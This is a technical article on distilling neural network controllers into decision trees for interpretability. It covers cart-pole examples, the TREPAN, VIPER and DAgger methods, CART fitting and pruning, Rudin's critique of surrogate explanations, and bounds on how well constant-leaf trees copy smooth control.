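# Decision trees as explanations of neural network controllers: leaf counts, fidelity and the loss of smooth control

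## Explaining a neural controller with a decision tree

A neural network can learn to control a machine, taking measurements such as positions and speeds as input and outputting a force, torque or thrust many times a second. Such networks often control well, but nobody can see from their weights why a given input leads to a given output. A common remedy is to record what the network does in many situations, fit a much simpler model to the records, and study that model instead. The simpler model is often a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 34 works that explain a learned controller through a simpler model, and half of them use decision trees.

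### A pole on a cart

The usual first example is a pole hinged to a cart on a track. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The system's *state*, s, consists of four numbers: the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. The push is the *action*, a. A *policy*, or controller, is a function that maps states to actions, a = π(s).

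Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, used a simulated version in which the push can be any number between −3 and 3. The *reward* is one point for every time step in which the pole stays within about 12 degrees of upright, up to 1,000 steps. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to raise the total reward, or *return*. Their trained network has two hidden layers of 256 units, with about 67,000 weights in total, and it earned the full 1,000 points in every test episode. The trained network being explained is called the *teacher*, and the simpler model that imitates it is called the *surrogate*.

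The decision tree below is a surrogate for such a teacher, with thresholds and forces invented for illustration. Angles, speeds and forces are positive to the right.

```
Is ω greater than 0.2 radians per second?
  yes -> force +2
  no  -> Is θ less than -0.02 radians?
           yes -> force -2
           no  -> force 0
```

To read it, start at the top with the current state. If the pole leans slightly right and rotates right at 0.3 radians per second, the first test comes out "yes" and the action is a push of 2 to the right, which drives the cart back under the pole. The three end points are the *leaves*. Each leaf stands for one region of states and holds the action for all of them, so the whole tree amounts to a short formula:

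- π(s) = 2 if ω > 0.2
- π(s) = −2 if ω ≤ 0.2 and θ < −0.02
- π(s) = 0 otherwise

A brief look at this tree reveals two oddities. It ignores the cart's position and velocity, so nothing in the policy stops the cart from drifting to the end of the track. It is also lopsided, with rotation speed triggering the push to the right and angle triggering the push to the left. The teacher may be lopsided in the same way, or three leaves may be too few to describe both sides, but we can't tell which from the tree alone.

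### What people want from the tree

The most ambitious use is an overview of the whole policy. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, extracted a 15-node tree from a cart-pole controller that could only push left or right. The tree's action depended on where along the track the cart stood, although balancing works the same way everywhere, and its left and right sides were not mirror images. They put both down to the training simulation, which always started from similar positions and in which the pole typically fell left first. That is a useful warning, because such a controller may fail from other starting points. (Their controller came from value iteration, a method that computes the best action for each cell of a grid of states, so it was not a neural network. The reading would go the same way for one.)

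A second use is to trace the reason for a single action. The path from the top of the tree to a leaf lists every condition that led to the action, however large the tree is. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 leaves each, but the paper still offers them as an audit trail, reporting for example that 18% of the splits test the distance to the nearest target. Nobody can hold 1,800 leaves in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a deep tree explainable, since one can always list the rules behind an action, but notes that people cannot work through its computations themselves. An overview of the controller therefore needs a small tree. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) cut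 a cart-pole tree down to six leaves without losing performance. They use the number of leaves as a proxy for readability, and concede that only user studies could show how good a proxy it is.

Finally, a program can check whether a tree obeys a safety rule. Each leaf has a fixed action, so if the machine's motion is roughly linear, the tree and the machine can be described by a finite set of linear inequalities, which a solver can search for a violation. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this for a cart-pole tree and proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, though only for the first ten time steps and under a linear approximation of the physics. They also checked a 31-node tree that plays a toy version of Pong, and the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree loses. After they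 added one test at the top of the tree, the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses.

### Explaining a network or replacing it

In the Pong case, the flaw was in the tree, since the original network did not lose from that starting point. The proof that followed is also about the tree, so it covers the player if the tree takes over the game. If the network keeps playing, the proof applies only as far as the network acts like the tree.

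A tree meant to replace a network rather than explain it does not need a teacher and can be trained directly as the controller. The evidence suggests that this often gives much smaller trees. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the best directly trained tree for cart-pole has two leaves, and the best one for a simulated lunar landing has 32. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) reports comparable rewards on the landing task for a directly trained tree with 32 leaves and a tree with more than 1,300 leaves extracted from a network by VIPER, the 2018 method of Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama. The difference in leaf counts somewhat overstates the gain in readability, because the smaller tree uses oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of several variables and are individually harder to read, but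 this probably does not account for the whole gap. A teacher's policy can be more intricate than the task requires, and a tree that imitates it needs extra leaves to copy that intricacy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) adds that the extracted policy performs poorly when the tree approximates the teacher poorly.

Someone who just wants a small, readable controller should therefore probably not begin with a surrogate. But explaining a network that is already running requires a surrogate fitted to that network's behaviour. A directly trained tree is a different policy that earns a similar reward, so it cannot be used to predict what the network will do next.

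### From TREPAN to VIPER

The method is about thirty years old, and it began with classification, not control. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented an algorithm named TREPAN. It addresses a weakness of ordinary tree growing: every split divides the data, so the lower splits rest on very few examples. A trained network removes this limit, since anyone can run it on new inputs. To choose a split deep in the tree, TREPAN generates fresh inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path so far, runs the network on them, and uses the network's outputs as labels. Each split rests on at least 1,000 cases. The algorithm always expands the node with the most to gain, scored as

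reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at node n, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree.

Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 internal nodes and tested them on four tasks, including heart disease and congressional votes. The trees gave the same class as the network on 85.7% to 95.9% of the test cases. They were also more accurate than trees grown directly from the data. On heart disease, the extracted tree was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for an ordinary tree and 84.5% for the network.

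In 1996 Breiman and Shang proposed born-again trees, which apply the same idea to ensembles by replacing many trees with one. In *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*, Zhou and Hooker (2016) pointed out that overfitting is not a concern when the data come from a model, because more labels are always available. Instability remains a problem, since two random samples from the same model can give different trees, and so different explanations. To address this, they keep sampling at each node until a statistical test indicates that a new sample would lead to the same split.

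Bastani and colleagues' 2017 work aimed to improve both accuracy and stability by sampling inputs directly inside each node's region. The born-again method samples from the whole input space and discards inputs that miss the node, which leaves almost none for the deep nodes. The 2017 trees had higher fidelity than those grown by CART, the standard algorithm, on every problem tested, including two control tasks. On mountain car, where a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill, their tree matched the controller's action in 81.3% of test states, against 78.6% for CART. On a pendulum with continuous torque, the mean squared difference from the controller's action was 0.56, against 1.66 for CART. Both tasks came with only 100 sampled states, so a good part of the gain probably comes from the extra labels that the new sampling provides, not from a better way of growing trees. The trees were also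 more repeatable. When the group repeatedly extracted trees from one diabetes model, two trees shared 67% of their nodes on average, against 25% for born-again trees.

In control, unlike classification, a controller's mistakes change which states it reaches next. VIPER, which followed in 2018, addresses this by letting the tree run the system while the teacher supplies the right action for each state that comes up. It gives more weight to states where a mistake would do more harm.

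### Rudin's objection

The best-known criticism of this approach appeared the same year, in Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argued that such explanations "must be wrong", because a surrogate that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust either the surrogate or the model. Rudin recommends building an interpretable model from the start, which for a controller would mean training the decision tree directly.

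Running the surrogate and the teacher on the same fresh states and counting their disagreements bounds how often the explanation is wrong, but only for states like the tested ones. The bound is also an average, so it can hide large errors in individual leaves. If the two disagree on a share ε of all states and a leaf covers a share p, the disagreement within that leaf can be as high as ε/p, capped at 1. With 90% overall agreement, a leaf that covers 5% of the states could be wrong everywhere, so relying on a particular rule requires measuring agreement for that rule. Disagreements also differ in how much they affect the reward. Bastani and colleagues built an example in which a policy that departs from the teacher in a single state earns nothing, while another that departs from it in nearly every state earns almost the full reward.

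Rudin's second argument, that a surrogate can match a model's outputs and still rely on different variables, is harder to answer. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of the same. But COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

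A similar problem arises in cart-pole. Bastani and colleagues noted that the cart's position was highly correlated with its velocity in their simulation, so a policy could use either one. A tree fitted to such data might test position where the teacher responds to velocity, and comparing their actions on ordinary states would not reveal the difference. High fidelity alone supports claims about what the teacher does but not about how it arrives at its actions, so their claim that a tree with good fidelity "mirrors the computation" of the model is too strong. With a controller, unlike with court records, one can partly address the problem by setting the simulator to states that break the correlation and checking whether the teacher's action follows position or velocity.

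### When the action is a number

Most of the early results come from tasks with discrete outputs, which favour trees. All four of TREPAN's tasks were classification, and the cart-pole controllers of 2017 and 2018 mostly chose between left and right. A policy with two actions divides the states into a "left" region and a "right" region. A leaf inside one region copies the teacher exactly, so errors arise only where a leaf straddles the border. Giving each leaf one fixed action therefore does little harm in these tasks. On left-or-right cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues needed only two leaves for a perfect score.

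Results vary more when actions are continuous. When the same group moved to a cart-pole with continuous force, they put linear formulas in the leaves instead of constants. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, their regression tree scored 4,014 points against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, almost 4,900 of them leaves. Ringer and Tokic capped their trees at 1,024 leaves and scored 5,023 on half-cheetah against the teacher's 8,898, and 1,815 against 3,917 on a walking robot. They suspect that the cap caused the lower scores. Yet under the same cap their trees matched the teacher on a simulated swimmer and on a mountain car with continuous force, so continuous actions do not always reduce reward.

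Reward may also fail to show what is lost when a tree replaces a network. Al-Tamari and Kadour fitted a tree at most seven tests deep to their pole-balancing network, and it kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in 50 out of 50 episodes. But the tree switched rapidly between pushes in opposite directions, where the network had varied its force smoothly. This was a student project on one simple task, but the reason for the switching is general. A tree with constant leaves can apply only as many different forces as it has leaves, and it jumps from one to the next at every border. How much of a network's smooth control is lost when such a tree replaces it, and can any of that smoothness be restored before the tree becomes too large to read?

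## Fitting the baseline tree

A careless fit makes a tree look worse than it has to. Poor data and bad settings cause trouble similar to the jerky control that constant leaves can produce, so one should rule them out before attributing the jerkiness to the leaves. Fitting takes four steps: collect states and the teacher's actions, grow the tree, decide whether several actions share one tree, and prune. A controller differs most from an ordinary prediction problem in the first step.

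### Collecting states and actions

The simplest approach, *behaviour cloning*, fits the tree to records of the teacher's own runs. These cover too few states, because a good teacher rarely reaches states it has to recover from. Suppose the teacher keeps the pole within 1 degree of upright. The tree's pushes are coarser, so under its control the pole may reach 3 degrees, where the tree has no data. The tree's outermost leaf covers all larger angles, so at 3 degrees the tree still gives the push that suited 1 degree, and the pole will probably fall.

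How fast such errors can grow is the subject of a bound discussed by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ε be the probability that the surrogate's action differs from the teacher's in a state that the teacher visits, and let each time step cost at most 1. In a run of T steps, the chance of a first mistake is at most Tε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. The extra cost can therefore reach T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, this comes to 1,000, the highest cost possible. (For a tree with constant leaves the formula is no use as a number, since ε counts any mismatch and the tree's force almost never equals the teacher's exactly. The mechanism is the same.)

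More data from the teacher does not solve the problem. Ross and colleagues showed this with a kart-racing game in which a human player was the teacher and the surrogate was a linear formula that computed a steering value between −1 and 1 from the screen image. The surrogate kept falling off the track however many laps the player recorded, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of steering back from the edge.

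One remedy is to disturb the teacher while it drives. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, add random noise to the action that the machine executes, but record the action that the teacher chose. The teacher then has to correct the disturbance, and its corrections enter the data. The noise should be about as large as the surrogate's own errors. For a single action, this means a variance of

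σ² = average of (π̂(s) − π\*(s))²,

where π\* is the teacher and π̂ the current surrogate. If a first tree is typically off by 0.3, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 should take the teacher to roughly the states that the tree would reach. The match is loose, because a tree's errors follow a pattern within each leaf and are not random. Laskey and colleagues also rescale the noise to a guess at the final surrogate's error, since early surrogates are worse than the last one.

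A second remedy changes how often each state appears. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, scale every continuous state variable to the range from 0 to 1 and group the recorded states into clusters. They then pick cluster centres with equal probability, add noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and compute the teacher's action at the resulting points. A region the teacher visits thousands of times thus counts no more than one it passes through briefly. However, the noise can create impossible states. For example, a controller often receives a pendulum's angle as a sine and a cosine. Adding noise to each separately gives pairs that match no angle, and the actions the network outputs for those pairs are meaningless.

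DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, is the most direct remedy, because the surrogate itself produces the states:

```
D = states and actions from the teacher's own runs
repeat N times:
    fit a tree to D
    run the tree and record the states it reaches
    compute the teacher's action in each of those states
    add these states and actions to D
return the best tree on fresh runs
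```

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as behaviour cloning plus a loop of interactive data collection. In the kart game, the surrogate almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted about 40,000 surrogates and found that DAgger gave higher rewards than behaviour cloning on both classic control tasks and simulated robots. Their averages mix trees with linear formulas and small networks, so the size of the gain for trees alone is unclear. On the robots, even DAgger's surrogates earned lower rewards than their teachers on average.

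DAgger has two known drawbacks, but neither is serious for a tree in a simulator. The first is repeated fitting, though Lopez-Miguel and colleagues needed only about 5 seconds to fit and evaluate CART trees for a mountain car and 15 seconds for half-cheetah, a running robot. The second is that half-trained surrogates take control. On a simulated humanoid, Laskey and colleagues found that these surrogates earned 80% less reward than the teacher, whereas adding noise to the teacher's actions reduced its reward by only 5%. That difference matters a great deal for a real robot, which can break, so noise is probably the better choice there. On the simulated walking tasks, noise worked about as well as DAgger.

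Early surrogates can also fill the data with useless repeats. When Ross and colleagues trained a surrogate to play Super Mario Bros., the character often got stuck against an obstacle, so the early rounds kept recording the same spot. Leaving the teacher in control for part of the time, and halving that share each round, raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030. They suspect that the teacher's moves freed the character and made the data more varied.

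DAgger's guarantee assumes a convex error function, which trees do not have, so a later tree can be worse than an earlier one. Bastani and colleagues therefore keep every tree and choose among them in the last line of the loop. The VIPER runs in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used up to 200,000 samples per tree and tested each tree 50 times. Most of the computing time went into training the teacher.

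Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, point out that some of the states DAgger adds might never occur under the teacher, yet they still affect the tree's structure. This is acceptable if the tree will replace the network, but it is a real drawback if the tree is meant to explain a network that stays in control, because leaves that describe recoveries from the tree's own mistakes are then unavailable to describe what the network normally does. A sensible compromise is to record which policy reached each state. One can then fit the tree with the added states at full weight and again at a low weight, and see whether the top splits change.

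### Growing the tree

CART starts with all the data in one leaf and splits it in two, then splits the parts. Each split compares one state variable with a threshold. For a leaf that holds n states with teacher actions a₁, …, aₙ, the error is the mean squared distance from their average ā:

H = (1/n) · Σ (aᵢ − ā)².

The leaf's action is ā, because no other constant gives a smaller squared error. For each variable j and threshold t, the algorithm sends the states with sⱼ ≤ t to the left and the others to the right, and computes

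G(j, t) = (n_left/n) · H_left + (n_right/n) · H_right.

The algorithm picks the pair (j, t) with the smallest G. It only needs to check thresholds between neighbouring data values, so an exhaustive search is still fast.

Averaging the teacher's actions in a leaf can produce an action that the teacher never takes. If the teacher pushes with −2 in half of the leaf's states and +2 in the other half, the leaf's action is 0. *DecisionTreeRegressor*, the regression tree in the Python library scikit-learn, can also use absolute error as its criterion, which sets the leaf's action to the median. When a leaf contains an uneven mix of two actions, the median is the more common one, so this option suits teachers that switch between extremes. The choice matters less for smooth teachers.

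For example, suppose the teacher is u = −0.7x, where x is the only state variable, and we record it at the eight points x = ±0.125, ±0.375, ±0.625 and ±0.875. The average action is 0, so a single leaf has a total squared error of 0.49 · Σx² = 0.49 · 2.625 = 1.286.

Now split at 0. The four actions on the left are 0.6125, 0.4375, 0.2625 and 0.0875. Their average is 0.35, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.153. The right side mirrors the left, so the error left over is 0.306, and the split has removed 76% of the total. The other thresholds do worse:

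| Threshold | Points left / right | Leaf actions | Remaining error | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 / 4 | 0.35 / −0.35 | 0.306 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 5 / 3 | 0.2625 / −0.4375 | 0.368 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 6 / 2 | 0.175 / −0.525 | 0.551 | 57% |
| 0.75 | 7 / 1 | 0.0875 / −0.6125 | 0.858 | 33% |

CART therefore splits at 0. If the number of leaves is limited, scikit-learn then grows the tree *best-first*, always splitting the leaf where a split removes the most error, weighted by the leaf's share of the data. A depth limit instead allows every branch the same number of tests, whether or not the branch needs them. For an explanation with a fixed number of leaves, best-first growth usually uses them better.

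In the example, splitting either half again would reduce the error equally, so with a budget of three leaves the choice between them is arbitrary. Splitting the right half at 0.5 gives the actions 0.35, −0.175 and −0.525 and removes 86% of the original error. The resulting tree is lopsided although the teacher is perfectly symmetric. A better three-leaf tree has thresholds at −0.25 and 0.25 and the actions 0.4375, 0 and −0.4375, and it removes 89%. CART doesn't find this tree because its first split would have to be at −0.25 or 0.25, and either one removes less error than a first split at 0. Lopsidedness like that of the earlier three-leaf cart-pole tree can therefore come from the algorithm alone.

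This drawback comes from using a greedy search. Scikit-learn's user guide, *Decision Trees*, notes that finding the best tree of a given size is computationally intractable in general. Practical algorithms therefore choose only the best next split.

### Several actions

Many machines need more than one action at a time. Half-cheetah, for example, has 17 state variables and six actions, one for each joint. One option is to fit a shared tree with six numbers in each leaf, choosing splits that minimise the squared error averaged over the six actions. The other is to fit a separate tree for each action.

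The shared tree is faster to fit and, according to scikit-learn's guide, often more accurate when the actions are correlated, as joint torques usually are. It also has one set of regions, so a reader can look up a state and see everything the controller does there. Separate trees can each use the variables that matter for one joint, so they are better for questions such as what drives the left knee. But six trees with 50 leaves each have 300 leaves to read, and their regions do not match. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested teachers by mirroring a rule from one side of the state space to the other. For two rule learners that fit one model per action, they could not apply the test to tasks with several actions because the regions for different actions did not match.

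A shared tree is therefore a reasonable default. If it still fits one action badly at a leaf count that works for the others, that action should probably have its own tree.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

Squared error gives a mistake the same weight in a safe state as in a dangerous one. This weakens DAgger's guarantee too. Ross and colleagues bound the reward the surrogate loses relative to the teacher by roughly uTε, where ε is now the mismatch rate on the states the surrogate itself reaches, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over right afterwards. When the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small. In cart-pole, a wrong push at a bad moment can drop the pole and lose all later reward, so u can be about as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again.

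VIPER addresses this with two quantities that many teachers learn during training. Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the machine takes action a in state s and the teacher controls it from then on. V(s) is the same for the teacher's own action. VIPER gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

which is the cost of the worst possible action. To take invented numbers, suppose that an upright pole has a value of 100 and the wrong push lowers it to 99, while a steeply leaning pole has a value of 90 and the wrong push lowers it to 10. The weights are 1 and 80. VIPER draws a new data set in which the leaning state appears 80 times as often, and runs ordinary CART on it. Passing the weights to the fitting routine has the same effect on average, without the randomness of the draw.

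VIPER can produce much smaller trees than plain DAgger. On the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes for a perfect score with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger.

Pong has three actions, but continuous control needs a different weight, partly because the worst action in a continuous range is usually an extreme one, such as full force in the wrong direction. A tree with reasonable leaves almost never makes that mistake. It typically pushes slightly too weakly or too strongly, and the weight should reflect the loss from that error. Li and colleagues criticise VIPER on related grounds, because it only separates right actions from wrong ones. They score each action by its own loss, V(s) − Q(s, a), but found that this score alone works only for large trees, so they add a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher.

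For small errors in a continuous action, the loss has a simple form. If the teacher's action a\* maximises Q and does not sit at the limit of the range, then Q is flat at a\*, and

Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a) ≈ ½ · k(s) · (a − a\*)²,

where k(s) measures how sharply Q curves downwards around a\*. This is CART's squared error with a weight of k(s) on each state, so the standard algorithm can use it directly. The difficulty is getting a reliable k(s). A learned Q-function may predict rewards well and still have unreliable curvature. For teachers without a Q-function, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the teacher assigns to each action. If the teacher draws its actions from a bell curve with spread σ(s), this gives k(s) = 1/σ(s)², so states where the teacher is most consistent count most. But many networks trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, use the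 same spread in every state, and then the weights are all equal.

The curvature weight is a natural fix rather than an established method. People often leave the weights out. Kohler and colleagues did not use VIPER's weights with PPO teachers or with teachers trained by SAC, a method for continuous actions only. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues fitted their CART baseline using DAgger without weights, and describe it as VIPER without the Q-values. This is a fair baseline for smooth control, as long as readers don't credit it with the savings VIPER achieved on Pong.

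### Pruning

Pruning removes splits from a tree that has grown too large. *Cost-complexity pruning* puts a price α on each leaf and looks for the subtree with the smallest total

R_α(T) = R(T) + α · |T|,

where R(T) is the tree's mean squared error on the training data and |T| its number of leaves. To find that subtree, the algorithm computes for every internal node the price at which its branch stops being worthwhile:

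α_eff = (error with the node as a leaf − error of its branch) / (leaves in the branch − 1).

The algorithm weights each node's error by the node's share of the data. It repeatedly cuts the branch with the lowest α_eff, called the *weakest link*, until every remaining branch has an α_eff greater than α.

In the earlier example, the tree with four leaves and thresholds at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.0077. Undoing the split at either −0.5 or 0.5 saves one leaf and raises the error by 0.0153. Undoing all three splits saves three leaves and raises the error by 0.153, or 0.051 per leaf. The two outer splits are therefore the weakest links. Once they are removed, undoing the split at 0 raises the error by a further 0.1225. A penalty per leaf between 0.0153 and 0.1225 therefore gives the tree with two leaves, and a lower penalty keeps all four. No penalty gives the lopsided tree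 with three leaves that came from the leaf limit, because the two outer splits have the same α_eff and are pruned together.

Trees are usually pruned because their training data are noisy. For example, two patients with identical measurements can have different outcomes, so a tree that fits every patient also fits chance differences between them. A deterministic teacher always gives the same action for the same state, so any difference between two labels is a real feature of its behaviour, and extra leaves normally keep improving the fit on new states. The standard method of choosing α by the error on held-out data therefore tends to keep a very large tree.

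The deep splits are still subject to sampling error because they rest on few states, and collecting more labels is a better way to reduce it. Bastani and colleagues' 2017 method draws new states inside each leaf before splitting it. They proved that, as the number of samples grows, the resulting tree converges to the one that greedy search would find with infinite data. Because that search is greedy, it can still miss better combinations of splits.

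Many teachers choose their actions at random around a mean during training, and recording those actions instead of the mean reintroduces noise into the labels. The same happens if the network uses an input that the tree lacks, such as the previous action, because two states with identical tree inputs can then have different labels. In both cases, correcting the data is better than pruning the tree.

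With clean labels, pruning is still useful for making the tree smaller. The penalty α then sets how much accuracy a leaf must add to be worth the extra reading, so it should be chosen together with the leaf count. Pruning also has one advantage over stopping early. Suppose a teacher pushes right when position and velocity have the same sign and left when they differ. Splitting on either variable alone removes almost no error, so best-first growth delays that split and may never reach it within the leaf limit. A fully grown tree is likely to contain the useful pair of splits somewhere, and pruning decides whether to keep a branch based on the error of the whole branch. It therefore makes sense to grow a tree several times larger than the leaf limit, prune it back, and compare it with a best-first tree of the same size. By default, scikit-learn neither limits the number of leaves nor prunes,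 so a tree fitted with the standard settings will usually be far too large to read.

### Faults and their symptoms

Several faults leave recognisable marks on the finished tree.

- Most thresholds lie close to the resting point, and one or two leaves cover all the large tilts. The cause is usually an excess of resting states. In a run of 1,000 steps, the pole may be almost upright for 950. If the teacher's pushes average 0.1 in strength there and 2 elsewhere, a tree that never pushes at all is off by only about 0.2 on average, so the overall error looks harmless. Resampling by clusters helps. So does checking the minimum leaf size, since a minimum of 5% of the data would allow a single leaf for all 50 of the other states.

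- In a shared tree, one action follows the teacher well and another barely changes from leaf to leaf. This points to unscaled actions. If a thrust varies by 300 newtons and a nozzle angle by 0.1 radians, their variances are 90,000 and 0.01, and the splits will ignore the angle. Dividing each action by its standard deviation before fitting solves this. State variables need no scaling for CART, because a threshold depends only on their order, but clustering and added noise do require it.

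- The error on fresh states stops falling however many leaves the tree has. The labels are probably noisy. After noise injection, a common slip is to record the action that the machine executed instead of the one the teacher chose.

- The tree matches the teacher's records closely but loses control soon after it takes over. This is the drift that DAgger corrects. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues likewise observed that a lower squared error did not always bring a higher reward, because small deviations build up over a run.

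- The splits change when one redraws the data. Two candidate splits are then nearly tied, often because two state variables are correlated, and a few different samples decide between them. More labels help, but slowly. The 67% of matching nodes in Bastani and colleagues' diabetes test took 20,000 samples per split, and a tenth as many still gave 52%. Fixing the random seed only hides the problem, since it reproduces the same tree from the same data. A better check is to fit ten trees to ten fresh samples and note which of the top splits recur, because a split that appears in only some of them is weak ground for any statement about the teacher.

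## Why constant leaves copy a smooth controller poorly

Even with clean data, sensible weights and careful pruning, constant leaves cause some error. Al-Tamari and Kadour plotted the force from their cart-pole tree against the network's force in the same states, and the points fell into horizontal bands, one for each force the tree can apply. The bands followed the line of perfect agreement, but within each band the network's force varied while the tree's stayed the same. For a linear teacher, one can calculate this error exactly, and it depends heavily on how many state variables the teacher responds to.

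### One state variable

The teacher is again u = −0.7x, but x can now fall anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability, instead of at eight points. If L leaves of equal width divide this range, each is 2/L wide, and the teacher's action changes by 0.7 · 2/L = 1.4/L across each leaf. Each leaf's constant action is the teacher's action at the middle of the leaf, so the actions of neighbouring leaves differ by 1.4/L. The largest error, at the edges of a leaf, is half of that, 0.7/L.

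For the average error, we need the variance of a quantity that is spread evenly over an interval of width w, which is w²/12. The teacher's action is spread over a width of 1.4 in total and 1.4/L within a leaf. The share of the variance that the tree leaves unexplained is therefore

((1.4/L)² / 12) / (1.4² / 12) = 1/L²,

and the share it explains is 1 − 1/L². Leaves of unequal width do worse.

| Leaves | Jump between neighbours | Largest error | Variance explained |
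|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 93.8% |
| 8 | 0.175 | 0.0875 | 98.4% |
| 16 | 0.0875 | 0.0438 | 99.6% |

The share of variance explained makes the tree look like a closer copy than it is, because the unexplained share falls with the square of the leaf count, while the jumps between leaves shrink only in proportion to it. Four leaves explain almost 94% of the variance, yet each jump is a quarter of the teacher's whole range. Cutting the jumps to 1% of the range takes 100 leaves, even though the teacher itself can be written as a single number.

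### Several state variables

Most controllers respond to more than one variable. Suppose there are d of them, all independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the teacher responds equally to each:

u = −k · (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d).

A tree with single-variable splits divides the states into boxes. The argument below puts an upper bound on how much of the variance any division into L boxes can explain, including divisions that no tree could produce.

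Start with one box with sides l₁, …, l_d. The variables are independent inside the box, so their variances add up, and the variance of the teacher's action there is k² · (l₁² + … + l_d²)/12. For the whole state space, where every side is 2, it is k² · 4d/12. The box's variance as a fraction of the total is therefore

(1/d) · [(l₁/2)² + … + (l_d/2)²].

This is the arithmetic mean of d positive numbers, so it is at least their geometric mean, p^(2/d), where p = (l₁/2) · … · (l_d/2) is the box's share of the state space. The two means are equal only if all sides of the box are equal, so for a given volume a cube has the least variance.

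Now average over all the boxes, weighting each by its share pᵢ. The unexplained fraction is at least the sum of pᵢ · pᵢ^(2/d) = pᵢ^(1 + 2/d). Since the shares add up to 1 and the exponent is greater than 1, this sum is smallest when every share is 1/L. It then equals L · (1/L)^(1 + 2/d) = L^(−2/d). Hence

share of variance explained ≤ 1 − L^(−2/d).

With d = 1, this is the earlier formula. To explain 95%, L must be at least 20^(d/2):

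| State variables | Leaves needed for 95%, at least | Numbers in a linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 |
| 4 | 400 | 5 |
| 8 | 160,000 | 9 |

These counts are optimistic, because a tree usually can't produce equal cubes. With 16 leaves and eight variables, the bound is 50%, but reaching it would require cutting every axis into 1.41 pieces, which is impossible. A tree can instead cut four of the axes in half. Each halved variable keeps a quarter of its variance within a leaf, and the other four keep all of theirs. The unexplained share is (4 · ¼ + 4 · 1)/8 = 62.5%, so the tree explains 37.5%.

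No tree with 16 leaves does better on this teacher. A split that divides a share p of the states into fractions t and 1 − t removes at most 3p · t(1 − t)/d of the total variance, where d is the number of variables. The product t(1 − t) is at most a quarter of the split's entropy in bits, and the entropies of all splits, weighted by p, add up to at most log₂ L for a tree with L leaves. Such a tree therefore explains at most 3 · log₂ L/(4d) of the variance. With eight variables, doubling the number of leaves raises this limit by only 9.4 percentage points, and the best tree with 256 leaves explains 75%.

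The difficulty extends beyond linear teachers. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives an error bound for decision trees that approximate a much wider class of functions, and this bound also improves exponentially more slowly as the number of dimensions grows.

### Flat leaves and jumps at the borders

A constant leaf has two defects, which need different remedies. Inside the leaf, the tree's output stays fixed even when the teacher's output changes. At the border, the tree's output jumps, so a tiny change in input produces too large a change in output. Friedman (1990), in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines*, listed these as separate problems of tree regression. He considered the jumps more serious, and wrote that making the function continuous is usually enough to improve its accuracy dramatically.

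One can give each region a linear formula instead of a constant, soften the borders, or do both:

| | Hard borders | Soft borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Constant outputs** | CART | soft trees, fuzzy rules with constants |
| **Linear outputs** | trees with linear leaves | TSK systems with linear formulas |

A *linear leaf* outputs a linear function of the inputs instead of a constant, so it can match the teacher's slope. One such leaf copies the linear teacher exactly, for any number of variables. A gently curving teacher needs several, but halving a leaf's width cuts its largest error to about a quarter, compared with half for a constant leaf. The output still jumps where neighbouring formulas give different values at their border, but these jumps are usually much smaller than CART's.

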